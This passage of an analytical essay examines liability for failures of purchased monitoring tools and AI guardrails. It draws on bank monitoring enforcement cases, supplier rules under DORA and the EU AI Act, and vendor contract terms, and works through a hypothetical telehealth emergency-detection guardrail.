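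Junior staff at Metro had seen the danger. In January 2018 a committee that included senior managers agreed to review the rejected data, but then deleted the decision from its minutes because nobody had yet substantiated the concern. The committee did not return to the subject until the bank found the timestamp error in April 2019. When the FCA investigated, Metro could not identify who had been responsible before 2020 for ensuring the monitor's data were complete.

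The repair did not recover the missed transactions, because the monitor could not process anything with an old date. Metro had to recreate the checks separately, and finished in March 2022. This work led to 153 further reports of suspicious activity. The bank had already filed 1,403 reports on the same group of customers, but some of the new ones came years late.

A wrong setting in Starling Bank's monitor limited its search to sanctioned people with UK citizenship or residency. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank, at least one sanctioned person opened an account. The monitor produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers between July 2022 and January 2023, and nobody asked why during that time because the bank did not track how many alerts it received. In March 2021, the FCA had written to Starling that the bank in practice screened customers only against listed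 people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling took almost two more years to trace the gap to the faulty setting.

Banks in Australia must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. Commonwealth Bank's software identified large deposits at its cash deposit machines by searching for two transaction codes. To remove an error message from its online banking service, the bank gave some deposits a third code but did not add that code to the search. The mistake came to light in August 2015, according to the facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018). The bank sent AUSTRAC a report about a suspicious customer, and AUSTRAC noticed that it had never received the separate reports due on two of the deposits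 mentioned.

Over the same period, Commonwealth Bank had another fault in its transaction monitoring. A merger of data from two systems left 778,370 accounts with a blank in the field that showed whether they were personal or commercial, and some rules would not run properly without it. The bank itself found the coding error in June 2014 but did not finish filling in the field until October 2015.

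JPMorgan had a procedure for checking that its trade monitors received complete data, but it exempted data that came directly from exchanges, which it assumed was a "golden source" that needed no testing. The CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024) notes that when the bank settled charges of spoofing (placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, in order to mislead the market) in 2020, it told the CFTC that it had improved its surveillance, which by then covered more than 40 exchanges. The bank says it did not know about the gaps at the time, so the faulty monitoring had misled the bank and, through its statements, the CFTC.

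Three US authorities penalised JPMorgan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the bank $250 million and required it to seek the OCC's approval before adding new trading venues (OCC, 2024). The Federal Reserve added $98 million, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance* (2024). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) set its penalty at $200 million but credited $100 million of the other payments toward it (CFTC, 2024). The OCC ended its order in March 2026 without explaining why, Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reports.

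### Whether the banks had bought the tools

Only the JPMorgan case clearly involves a purchased monitor. The bank began using a third-party system for futures trading in about 2014. The CFTC's order names one outside product, SMARTS, when it describes the earlier settlement, but does not criticise the product. The data were missing because of how JPMorgan had configured its own feeds.

The origin of the other tools is less clear. Commonwealth Bank operated its monitoring platform itself, but the agreed facts do not show who wrote the software. Metro listed its requirements for a monitor, which a bank would do whether it was buying or building one. One of Starling's failings was that it checked payments with a tool designed for checking customers, which suggests a ready-made product. The regulators did not identify a supplier in their accounts of these faults, and they penalised only the banks.

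In all four cases, the fault lay in the data or settings that the bank gave the monitor. A vendor would have had a good defence, so the cases don't show that regulators let guilty vendors escape. *Metro Bank*, by the law firm Hickman & Rose, notes that the FCA also criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within about three years, and that problems with incoming data seem to recur. The cases also don't show that vendors' own mistakes are rare, because a regulator investigates the firms it supervises and writes about what those firms did wrong. If a vendor's detection method were poor, the notice would probably describe a bank that had failed to test it.

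### The checks that would have found the faults

Simple counts would have revealed most of these faults. Since December 2020, Metro's database has sent the monitor a daily file stating how many records it should have received, and staff get an email if the totals do not match. The FCA concluded that Metro could have found the timestamp error sooner if it had introduced such a check in 2016. At Starling, a chart of weekly alerts would have shown that something had gone wrong by the summer of 2022.

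The telehealth company could use both checks. Suppose 6% of its conversations never reached the guardrail, the same share as the transactions that Metro's monitor rejected. That would be 60,000 conversations a year. If emergencies were spread evenly, about 120 would be among them, more than the 100 that the guardrail misses through inaccuracy. The company could find this fault in a day, because the guardrail's log would be missing about 164 of the roughly 2,740 conversations it handles daily.

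Counting alerts would also reveal a guardrail that had stopped working altogether. The one in the example correctly flags 1,900 emergencies a year, or 5.2 a day. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a day with none is e^(−5.2), or about 0.55%, so the nurse should see about two such days a year. Two in a row should happen about once in 90 years, so a nurse who had received no alerts for two days would have good reason to call the engineers.

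Neither check would show that the guardrail catches 95% of emergencies instead of 98%, because all the conversations would still arrive and the number of alerts would look normal.

### Bringing suppliers inside the perimeter

Holding the customer responsible works less well when hundreds of customers depend on the same supplier. If a large cloud company fails, many banks may stop working at once, and fining each one would do little to prevent it. The EU, the UK and the US have each responded by extending regulation to some suppliers.

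DORA, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, sets up an Oversight Framework for critical technology suppliers. To decide which suppliers are critical, the EU's financial authorities consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. More detailed criteria from 2024 use 10% as a screening figure. The authorities apply it to the share of firms of one kind, such as banks or insurers, that depend on the supplier for critical functions, and to the share of assets those firms hold.

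The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Most of the others provide telecoms, data centres or IT services. A guardrail startup with 20 banks as customers would serve far less than a tenth of the EU's thousands of banks. It would come closer on assets if those customers were very large, but it would also have to support a critical function and be hard to replace. DORA also lets a supplier ask to be designated, but a small one has little reason to, because designation brings inspections.

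A bank that gets its guardrail from Amazon has a vendor on the EU's list of critical suppliers. EU authorities can inspect these suppliers and impose daily penalties if they withhold information, but can only recommend that they change their practices. Most of the pressure on the vendor would still come through the bank, because national supervisors can require banks to stop using the service if the vendor ignores a recommendation.

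Under a 2023 law, the UK Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. There is no numerical threshold, but the Treasury must consider how important the services are and how many firms, and of what type, use them. The regime's rules took effect in January 2025, and a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. A small guardrail vendor would be unlikely to meet this test unless several major banks had let its guardrail control a function such as payments.

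The US Bank Service Company Act of 1962 covers companies of any size that perform certain services for a bank. Federal banking agencies may examine that work as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. The act mentions tasks such as sorting cheques, preparing statements and bookkeeping, along with "similar functions", and the agencies have long applied it to data processing. A small vendor that screens a bank's transactions could therefore be covered, but a guardrail on the bank's customer-service chatbot is a less certain case. In practice examiners concentrate on the largest suppliers, so a startup could go years without an examination even if the act covers it.

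The European and British regimes also focus on disruption rather than lapses in accuracy. European Parliament's *Digital finance* describes DORA as meant to keep the financial sector operating through serious disruption. A guardrail that catches 95% of what it should, instead of the advertised 98%, causes no disruption. It still answers every request on time, and its customers continue to believe the advertised figure. A supervisor that asked a critical supplier only about outages, backups and cyberattacks would not discover the shortfall.

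None of the three regimes covers the vendor in the telehealth example, because its customer is not a financial firm. Outside finance, the EU AI Act gives some deployers duties, but no authority keeps a comparable list of critical suppliers for healthcare chatbots.

### Faults the firm could not see

The Australian case shows a practical advantage of keeping the duty in one place. AUSTRAC asked Commonwealth Bank about two missing reports on 11 August 2015, and by 24 September it had received all 53,506 missing reports. AUSTRAC did not first have to establish whether the bank, a software company or a contractor had forgotten the third code. If they had shared the duty, each could have replied that the search was someone else's job.

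Leaving the duty with the firm also gives it a reason to test the tool. The four banks needed to do this because each controlled the data that went into its monitor. A vendor could not have known that Metro's database was holding back account records, or that Commonwealth Bank had created a new code. Ian McGinley, the CFTC's enforcement director, drew this lesson from the JPMorgan case and urged firms to check, "through testing and other means", that complete data reach their surveillance systems.

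The incentive to look for faults is weaker than it seems, however. Three of the banks found their main fault during other work or in a late review, after it had lasted from nearly three to more than five years, and JPMorgan's gaps lasted at least seven. A bank that finds and reports a fault can expect an investigation that it might have avoided by never looking. Metro notified the FCA six weeks after it discovered the timestamp error, but the 30% discount that reduced its penalty from £23.8 million was for agreeing to settle. A bank whose fault the regulator had discovered could have earned the same discount.

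A fair objection to the rule is that it punishes firms for faults they had no means of detecting. The four bank cases neither support nor refute this objection, because each bank could have found its fault by comparing counts, settings or lists. The telehealth company received complete data and configured its monitor correctly, but suffered because the vendor's detection method was worse than advertised. None of the four banks was in that situation, but it may become common for banks as they replace lists of rules with AI models they cannot inspect.

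Whether the objection succeeds depends on the kind of duty. The FCA punished Metro and Starling under a principle that requires a firm to take "reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively". Regulation 166.3 similarly requires diligent supervision. Under either standard, a firm that had run sensible tests and found nothing could argue that it had done its duty, even though its monitor had failed. Commonwealth Bank could not argue this about its late reports, because the law gave it ten business days for each one. A single missing code therefore produced 53,506 breaches, and the bank would still have been in breach if a vendor had secretly removed the code. The EU's new rule on outsourced anti-money-laundering tasks also treats the provider's mistakes as the firm's own, however careful the firm has been.

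A standard of reasonable care seems to suit purchased AI monitors better, provided that regulators specify what care involves. Counting records and alerts costs very little, so a firm has no good excuse for neglecting it. Running a set of test cases before purchase and after each update costs more, but any bank and most smaller deployers can afford it. Penalizing a firm for not also reading unflagged conversations in bulk would mainly punish it for having bought the tool.

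Strict duties may still be justified where the harm is serious, because the firm can absorb the cost more easily than its customers can. But these duties put pressure on the vendor only if the firm can recover some of the cost from it, which depends on their contract. A large bank can insist on audit rights and a liability cap high enough to matter. A small bank that buys the same guardrail on standard terms has the same duty to its regulator but much less bargaining power.

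## What the EU AI Act asks of the tool's supplier

The EU AI Act could reach vendors that banking regulators cannot, because it covers companies in almost every industry. Its main duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, and most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. If a company only supplies a tool to the provider, its main duty is to agree in writing with the provider what information and help it will give.

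These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A system already on the market on the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so a guardrail failure in 2029 could still fall outside the Act. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

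### Whether the tool is an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A guardrail built on a trained model fits this definition, but the vendor of one that compares each message with a list of words written by people is not a provider under the Act, because that guardrail does not infer. The same distinction applies to monitors. An evaluation is usually a service that ends in a report, which is not an AI system, although the software an evaluator uses to generate attacks may be one.

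The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that much ordinary software falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If they are right, fewer of the Act's rules apply to a crude guardrail than to a sophisticated one. But even the vendor of an AI-based guardrail has few duties as a provider unless its product is high-risk.

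### Whether it is a safety component

An AI system can be classed as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a regulated product. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official amendments, defines this as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

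The telehealth company's guardrail seems to meet both tests. Its purpose is to catch medical emergencies, and a miss can leave a patient without help. The European Commission's draft guidelines list detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as an example of a safety function, and false negatives (misses) as an example of failure. The guidelines also cover add-ons and remote services, so the guardrail would still be covered if the vendor ran it on its own servers. But they exclude purely financial loss, so the monitors that failed at Metro Bank and JPMorgan would not be safety components.

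A safety component is high-risk by this route only if one of the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I covers the product it belongs to and requires an outside body to assess that product. A chatbot is not such a product by default, but the telehealth assistant would be one if it counted as a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment under EU device law. An assistant that only books appointments does not need one, so a guardrail attached to it could be a safety component without being high-risk.

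The other way a system can be high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or triaging patients in emergency healthcare. A guardrail that picks out emergencies and passes them to a nurse does something close to triage. If a regulator agreed, the guardrail would be high-risk regardless of the system it was attached to, and its vendor would have a provider's full duties, including risk management, accuracy testing and instructions for use. The vendor could argue that the guardrail only forwards a conversation and the nurse decides how urgent it is. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but only if they pose no significant risk, which would be hard to show for a tool that could miss a heart attack.

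Most guardrails block abuse, leaks of personal data or answers on forbidden subjects, and have nothing to do with triage. They will usually not be high-risk unless the system they protect is a regulated product.

A vendor can influence whether its tool counts as high-risk, because under the Act a system's intended purpose depends on its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. But according to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to keep a tool out of that category if the vendor's examples or marketing promote those uses.

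### When a buyer becomes the provider

A company that buys a system can take on the provider's duties. Under the current rules, given in *Article 25* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a deployer or any other company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The telehealth company could become a provider in the last way if it licensed a general-purpose chatbot and set it up to advise patients on their symptoms.

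A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Adding a guardrail might qualify if, for instance, it wrongly blocks so many answers that the whole system becomes less accurate than its provider declared. Replacing the built-in safety filter with a purchased one would more clearly qualify. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain what counts as substantial.

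When a buyer takes over as provider, the original provider has to help it comply. The Digital Omnibus now specifies that the original provider must hand over technical documentation, tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it access for testing. This directly addresses a problem Reed and colleagues described, that regulated firms do not know about weaknesses a supplier has already found. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers of general-purpose systems will probably include such a statement.

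Article 25 also has a rule for safety components of medical devices and several other regulated products. If the manufacturer sells a high-risk component together with the product under its own name, the manufacturer counts as the component's provider. If the telehealth company's assistant were a medical device with the guardrail built in, the company would also be the guardrail's provider, even though it did not write the guardrail and cannot retrain it. The vendor would have only the duties of a supplier.

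### The agreement between provider and supplier

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated in" that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on "the generally acknowledged state of the art".

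The Commission marks this paragraph as amended, but the only addition is the term "AI model", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, which prints the old and new wording together. The paragraph now expressly covers a vendor that delivers a trained guardrail model for its customer to run, though such a vendor was probably covered before as the supplier of a component.

Evaluators are a harder case, because a test report does not become part of the system. The recital reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* supports including them, since it mentions suppliers whose services help with "model testing and evaluation", though recitals only explain the law and do not create duties. An evaluator that a provider hires to test its high-risk system therefore probably needs an agreement. An independent researcher who tests the same system and publishes the results does not need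 one, because the researcher supplies nothing to the provider.

Paragraph 4 does not list what the supplier must disclose. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to fill this gap. It proposes that a supplier provide, at a minimum, everything relevant to compliance that the provider cannot reasonably find out for itself. The more a component affects the risks of the whole system, the more the provider could ask for. A guardrail meant to prevent missed heart attacks affects those risks a great deal, so under this proposal its vendor would have to disclose how it measured the 98% catch rate, on which conversations and for which version, and give notice of updates.

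Vendors may object that such figures are trade secrets. Schnurr acknowledges that they may consider performance data sensitive, and suggests confidentiality agreements or, for the most sensitive material, disclosure to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. Recital 88 of the Act protects suppliers' trade secrets, but the paragraph of Article 25 that protects confidential information refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. A vendor that refused to disclose its miss rate would therefore rely mainly on the recital, and a provider could answer that it needs that number to comply with the Act's accuracy requirements.

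Schnurr would limit paragraph 4 to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The developer of the model inside a purchased guardrail would then deal only with the guardrail vendor, which would pass on what the provider needs. This is practical because a provider cannot sign agreements with companies it does not know about. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use. Paragraph 4 contains neither limit. Both would suit large suppliers such as Microsoft. Microsoft was among the companies that gave support or input to the series that included the paper, but Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

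Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the product is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that downloads an open-source guardrail can inspect and test it, but nobody has to tell the provider about known failures or new versions. A web service does not qualify merely because it costs nothing.

The Act allows the AI Office, its central enforcement body, to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements but does not require it to. In June 2026, Schnurr still discussed the terms as something the office might develop. They could help small providers, which have little power to negotiate with a large vendor, by giving them a standard request for test results.

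An agreement can satisfy paragraph 4 without requiring the vendor to pay for anything. The paragraph sets no minimum accuracy and does not forbid liability caps, so the telehealth vendor could promise full cooperation and still limit its liability to €60,000. Other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive, cover injured patients' own claims against the vendor.

### Whether the supplier can be fined

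The larger change for suppliers is in the article on penalties, where the Digital Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) by "providers and operators" to the offences that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the guardrail vendor had an annual turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €60,000, the same amount the telehealth company pays it in a year.

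The fine probably does not apply to every supplier. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. Paragraph 4 calls the supplier a "third party", which is not on that list. A vendor whose guardrail is an AI system is still covered as that system's provider, even if the guardrail is not high-risk. A vendor that sells a word-list filter or carries out evaluations by hand does not appear to be an operator. It would have a duty to make the agreement but would probably face no fine under the Act for failing to.

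A regulator could argue for a broader reading in which "operators" was meant to include the supplier, because paragraph 4 imposes duties only on the provider of the high-risk system and its supplier. None of the amending law's 47 recitals explains the addition. But an evaluator would have a good defence, because courts tend to read penalties narrowly and the Act's general instruction to member states to set penalties also refers to infringements by operators.

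### What the deployer must do

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, which the Omnibus left unchanged. A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor how the system works. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately. Banks and other financial firms meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

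The duty to assign competent people with real authority addresses part of Percy and d'Avila Garcez's complaint about their therapist, and it would also apply to the nurse. If most of the nurse's alerts were false alarms, a regulator could ask whether the company had provided the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. A separately purchased guardrail may keep its own logs on the vendor's servers. An investigator would need those logs, but Article 26 does not require the deployer or the vendor to keep them unless the guardrail is part of the high-risk system or is itself high-risk.

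### A guardrail added to a finished system

Paragraph 4 requires an agreement between a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system. A deployer that buys a finished system and attaches a guardrail to it is not the provider, so it cannot use paragraph 4 to demand anything from the guardrail vendor.

Reading the paragraph literally would not close this gap, because the deployer would still have no right to the vendor's information. On that reading, the guardrail is a tool "used" in a high-risk system, so the system's provider may have to make an agreement with the vendor, but the agreement would give the information to the provider. The provider may not even know that the guardrail exists. Recital 88 refers to tools "incorporated by the provider", and Schnurr infers from this phrase that the duty may apply only if the provider itself incorporated the tool.

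The gap does not exist in every case. If the guardrail is itself high-risk, its vendor is a provider and must supply instructions that state the guardrail's accuracy. If adding the guardrail counts as a substantial modification, the deployer becomes the provider of the whole system and paragraph 4 applies. Oddly, a deployer that adds a guardrail therefore gains a right to an agreement only if the change is substantial enough to make it the provider, with all the provider's duties.

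The Act takes this approach because the provider has to demonstrate that the system is accurate and safe, and needs information from its suppliers to do so. The deployer does not have to demonstrate this, and may have added the guardrail by choice. However, a deployer that relies on the guardrail to decide which conversations a human sees has made it part of its human oversight. Whether the deployer meets its oversight duty then depends on the tool's miss rate, but the Act gives it no right to learn that rate, so it would have to negotiate for the information in its contract.

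### The telehealth company as builder and as licensee

If the assistant advises patients on their symptoms and is a medical device that needs outside assessment, it is high-risk. If the assistant is high-risk and the guardrail is not, under the triage rule, the company's position depends on where the assistant came from.

If the company built the assistant and offers it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. Because the guardrail is part of its product, the company needs a written agreement with the vendor. That agreement should give the company enough technical access to run invented emergencies through the guardrail before launch and after each update, which would probably reveal the shortfall. If the company never asked for access, it could hardly blame the vendor alone for the missing information, because the paragraph requires both of them to make the agreement.

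If the company licensed a finished assistant and added the guardrail later, it is only a deployer. Before adding the guardrail, it has to check the developer's instructions, since a guardrail that blocks or reroutes messages may conflict with them. The guardrail vendor has no duty under the Act to explain the 98% figure. After a serious injury, the company must first inform the assistant's developer, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. It does not have to inform the guardrail vendor, even if the fault lies in the guardrail.

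| | Company built the assistant | Company licensed the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Company's role | Provider and deployer | Deployer |
| Who must show that the assistant is accurate | The company | The assistant's developer |
| Agreement with the guardrail vendor under paragraph 4 | Required | Not required |
| Fine for the vendor if there is no agreement | Possible if the guardrail is an AI system | None |

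Businesses often sell licensed software under their own brand. A company that puts its name on a high-risk system becomes the provider, which could move it from the right-hand column to the left. It can agree with the developer that the developer will keep the provider's obligations, but it may then lose its best argument for demanding an agreement with the guardrail vendor.

### Evaluators of general-purpose models

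Article 25(4) concerns high-risk systems, so it does not cover most of the work that Irregular did for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In that work, Irregular tested general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and have their own chapter in the Act. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they find. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026.

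A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with the Act. Developers that sign it must use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff for the most capable models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A qualified evaluator must have expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill in testing models and suitable information security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined.

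The evaluator signs nothing under the Code. The developer must choose someone qualified and answers to the Commission if the evaluation is inadequate. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code's commitment on responsibility requires developers to assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The commitment concerns who at the developer holds these responsibilities. It therefore gives the developer a good reason to decide who checks a test environment, but no regulator could use it to penalise an outside evaluator that left a network open.

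### Notified bodies

The Act directly regulates one group of outside assessors, called notified bodies, which are authorised under EU law to assess whether a product meets the rules before it is sold. If the telehealth company built its assistant, and the assistant is a medical device of the kind assumed above, a notified body would examine it, including the evidence that the guardrail works. For most uses on the Annex III list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body.

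Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body must not design, develop, market or use high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. A testing company owned by an AI developer, as Promptfoo would be after OpenAI's purchase, could not certify that developer's products. A notified body also needs enough permanent staff who know the relevant AI technology and data, and must be able to judge the work it gives to outside experts. It remains fully responsible for what its subcontractors do.

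A notified body must have appropriate liability insurance, unless the state assumes its liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act does not set the amount of cover. A breach of the Article 31 requirements carries the same maximum fine as a provider's breach. Whether patients can also recover money from a notified body is a separate question, which courts have faced in litigation over defective breast implants.

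Few organisations have experience assessing both medical devices and AI, so the Digital Omnibus made it easier for existing notified bodies to take on the work. Bodies already authorised under certain product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products if an authority has checked that they meet the Act's independence and competence requirements. They must apply for authorisation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in medical devices begin.

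## Holding the vendor to its contract and its advertised accuracy

A deployer that has compensated an injured person can try to recover the money from the vendor whose tool failed. To recover under the contract, it must show that the vendor broke a promise and that the contract allows compensation for that kind of loss. Even then, it can recover no more than the liability cap. Vendors usually write their standard terms so that a customer can recover little.

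### The terms vendors publish

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Bedrock Guardrails under the same customer agreement as its other services, last updated in June 2026. CrowdStrike, whose main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack, describes its usual warranty in its financial report for the quarter to April 2026. Two small specialist vendors also publish their terms. SovereignShield filters attacks on AI applications, and Sphyr, whose conditions are in its *Terms of Service & Acceptable Use Policy*, guards AI agents. The last product in the table, gpt-oss-safeguard, is an open-weight safety model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI released it in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard free-software licence.

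| Product | Promise about performance | Limit on what the supplier pays |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's Bedrock Guardrails | None ("as is") | A year's fees for the service at fault, and nothing for lost profits or consequential losses |
| CrowdStrike's Falcon | Meets general industry standards and broadly matches its online documentation | Varies by contract |
| SovereignShield's filter | None ("as is"), and no guarantee of catching every attack | Nothing for indirect or consequential losses, even if the attack passed through the filter |
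| Sphyr's agent guard | No promise to intercept every malicious request | Nothing for listed exclusions, such as harmful content |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | None ("as is") | Nothing, unless the law requires it or the supplier agrees in writing |

None of these suppliers promises in its terms to catch a particular share of harmful cases. CrowdStrike comes closest by promising to meet general industry standards, but that means little for guardrails, which have few agreed standards. CrowdStrike's terms may soon matter more for AI because it is buying Fiddler and Dreadnode.

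Sphyr's exclusions would settle many disputes over what its product is supposed to catch. The product examines data about each request and looks for strings that resemble passwords or keys, but it does not analyze the meaning of the text. A deployer that bought it to block dangerous medical advice could hardly blame the vendor if such advice got through.

A deployer that runs gpt-oss-safeguard has almost no chance of compensation if the model fails. However, it paid nothing for the model, can test it as much as it likes, and faces no unannounced updates because it keeps the same version until it decides to change.

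AWS may change a service at any time. It promises 12 months' notice only before it discontinues an important function that a customer is using, so customers would probably get no warning of a retrained filter that missed more cases. AWS's list of its responsibilities does not include letting customers audit a guardrail, and customers may not reverse-engineer one. Customers are also responsible for configuring the guardrail properly.

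The agreement's indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, mostly favour AWS. AWS will defend a customer against a claim that AWS's services infringe someone's intellectual property. But if an injured person sues AWS over a customer's use of a service, the customer has to cover AWS's losses, and the liability cap does not apply to that payment. A customer could therefore receive at most a year's fees for a faulty guardrail and, where the law allows, owe AWS an unlimited amount for the same failure.

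Liability caps are common among AI vendors. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In TermScout's sample, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81% of sellers of software as a service (programs that customers rent online). Only 17% of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the software contracts. Mack does not give the number of AI contracts or explain how TermScout chose them, so these figures are only a rough guide.

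Contracts for rented software usually cap damages at 12 months' fees, according to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why*. Jones Walker's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) reports that AI vendors often limit damages to monthly fees, but Mack's article does not mention this.

### Why an advertised rate may not bind the vendor

AWS advertises accuracy figures that it does not promise in its agreement. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes a tool that uses mathematical logic to check a model's answers, with "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS also claims up to 88% accuracy for a filter that detects harmful text and images. "Up to" leaves room for much worse results. The 99% figure also measures how well the tool recognises correct answers, but a buyer worried about misses needs to know how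 many wrong answers get through.

Accuracy can be misleading when harmful cases are rare. Of the telehealth company's million conversations a year, 998,000 do not describe an emergency. A guardrail that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% of the conversations correctly and miss every emergency.

A customer who relied on an advertised figure would also face a clause in AWS's agreement that supersedes all earlier representations, written or spoken. Under the same clause, AWS is not bound by additional terms related to a customer's questionnaire or request for proposals. A buyer that received a reassuring answer about the miss rate before signing would need AWS to agree to that answer as a contract term.

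Some vendors disclaim the accuracy of their own advertising. Lakera, which sells guardrails, does not warrant that the information on its website is accurate, and it limits its liability under the website's terms to 1,000 Swiss francs a year. These terms cover only the website, and customers who buy the product have a separate contract.

Vendors are more willing to make commitments about uptime. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* commits the company to commercially reasonable efforts to meet monthly uptime targets. Both sides can measure uptime easily, which is not true of a miss rate.

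### What the telehealth company could recover

At one injury per 60 missed emergencies, the guardrail's 60 excess misses should cause about one additional injury a year among the telehealth company's patients, at a cost of €300,000. The vendor would pay at most €60,000 of this, leaving the company with at least €240,000. The company also bears an expected €200,000 from the 40 misses it accepted when it bought a tool with an advertised 98% catch rate.

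On average, the vendor would pay less than the cap. If each of the 60 extra misses has an independent one-in-60 chance of causing an injury, there is about a 36% chance that none does in a given year, leaving the company no injury payment to recover. If the vendor paid €60,000 in each year with at least one extra injury, its average payment would be about €38,000 a year. In a year with three extra injuries, the company would lose €900,000 and recover only €60,000.

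Even these figures depend on the company having a valid claim. If the contract does not include the 98% rate, the company has to find another promise that the vendor broke. If the contract excludes consequential losses, as AWS's agreement does, the vendor can argue that compensation paid to a patient is one of them. If that argument succeeds, the company's only direct loss would be the difference in value between the guardrail it paid for and the one it got, which would probably be only part of the €60,000 fee.

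The cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to improve the tool. Suppose the vendor has 20 customers like this one. Raising the catch rate to 98% would prevent about €6 million of expected loss a year, but would save the vendor only about €760,000 in payments, even if every customer with an injury claimed successfully. The vendor might spend more for fear of losing customers, but customers are unlikely to leave over misses they have not discovered.

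There are fair arguments for a cap. The vendor earns €60,000 from this customer and does not control how many patients use the assistant, how the nurse responds or how severe an injury will be. To cover an expected loss of €300,000 in full, it would have to charge several times its present fee. But if the cap equals one year's fee, the most the vendor can owe is the same whether its guardrail catches 95% of emergencies or 60%.

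### A warranty that the buyer can test

Business Law Today (2024) recommends that buyers ask vendors to warrant an AI system's performance and accuracy and to cover some of the liability the system creates. A promise of "98% accuracy" alone would leave the parties to argue over which conversations count. A more useful warranty would specify how the parties choose the test conversations, what counts as a miss, which version of the system they test, and how often they repeat the test.

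For example, the telehealth company could keep its 1,000 invented emergencies secret from the vendor until the test, and the contract could treat 30 or more misses as a breach. A guardrail that really catches 98% of emergencies would fail the test by chance about one time in 50, and one that catches 95% would almost always fail.

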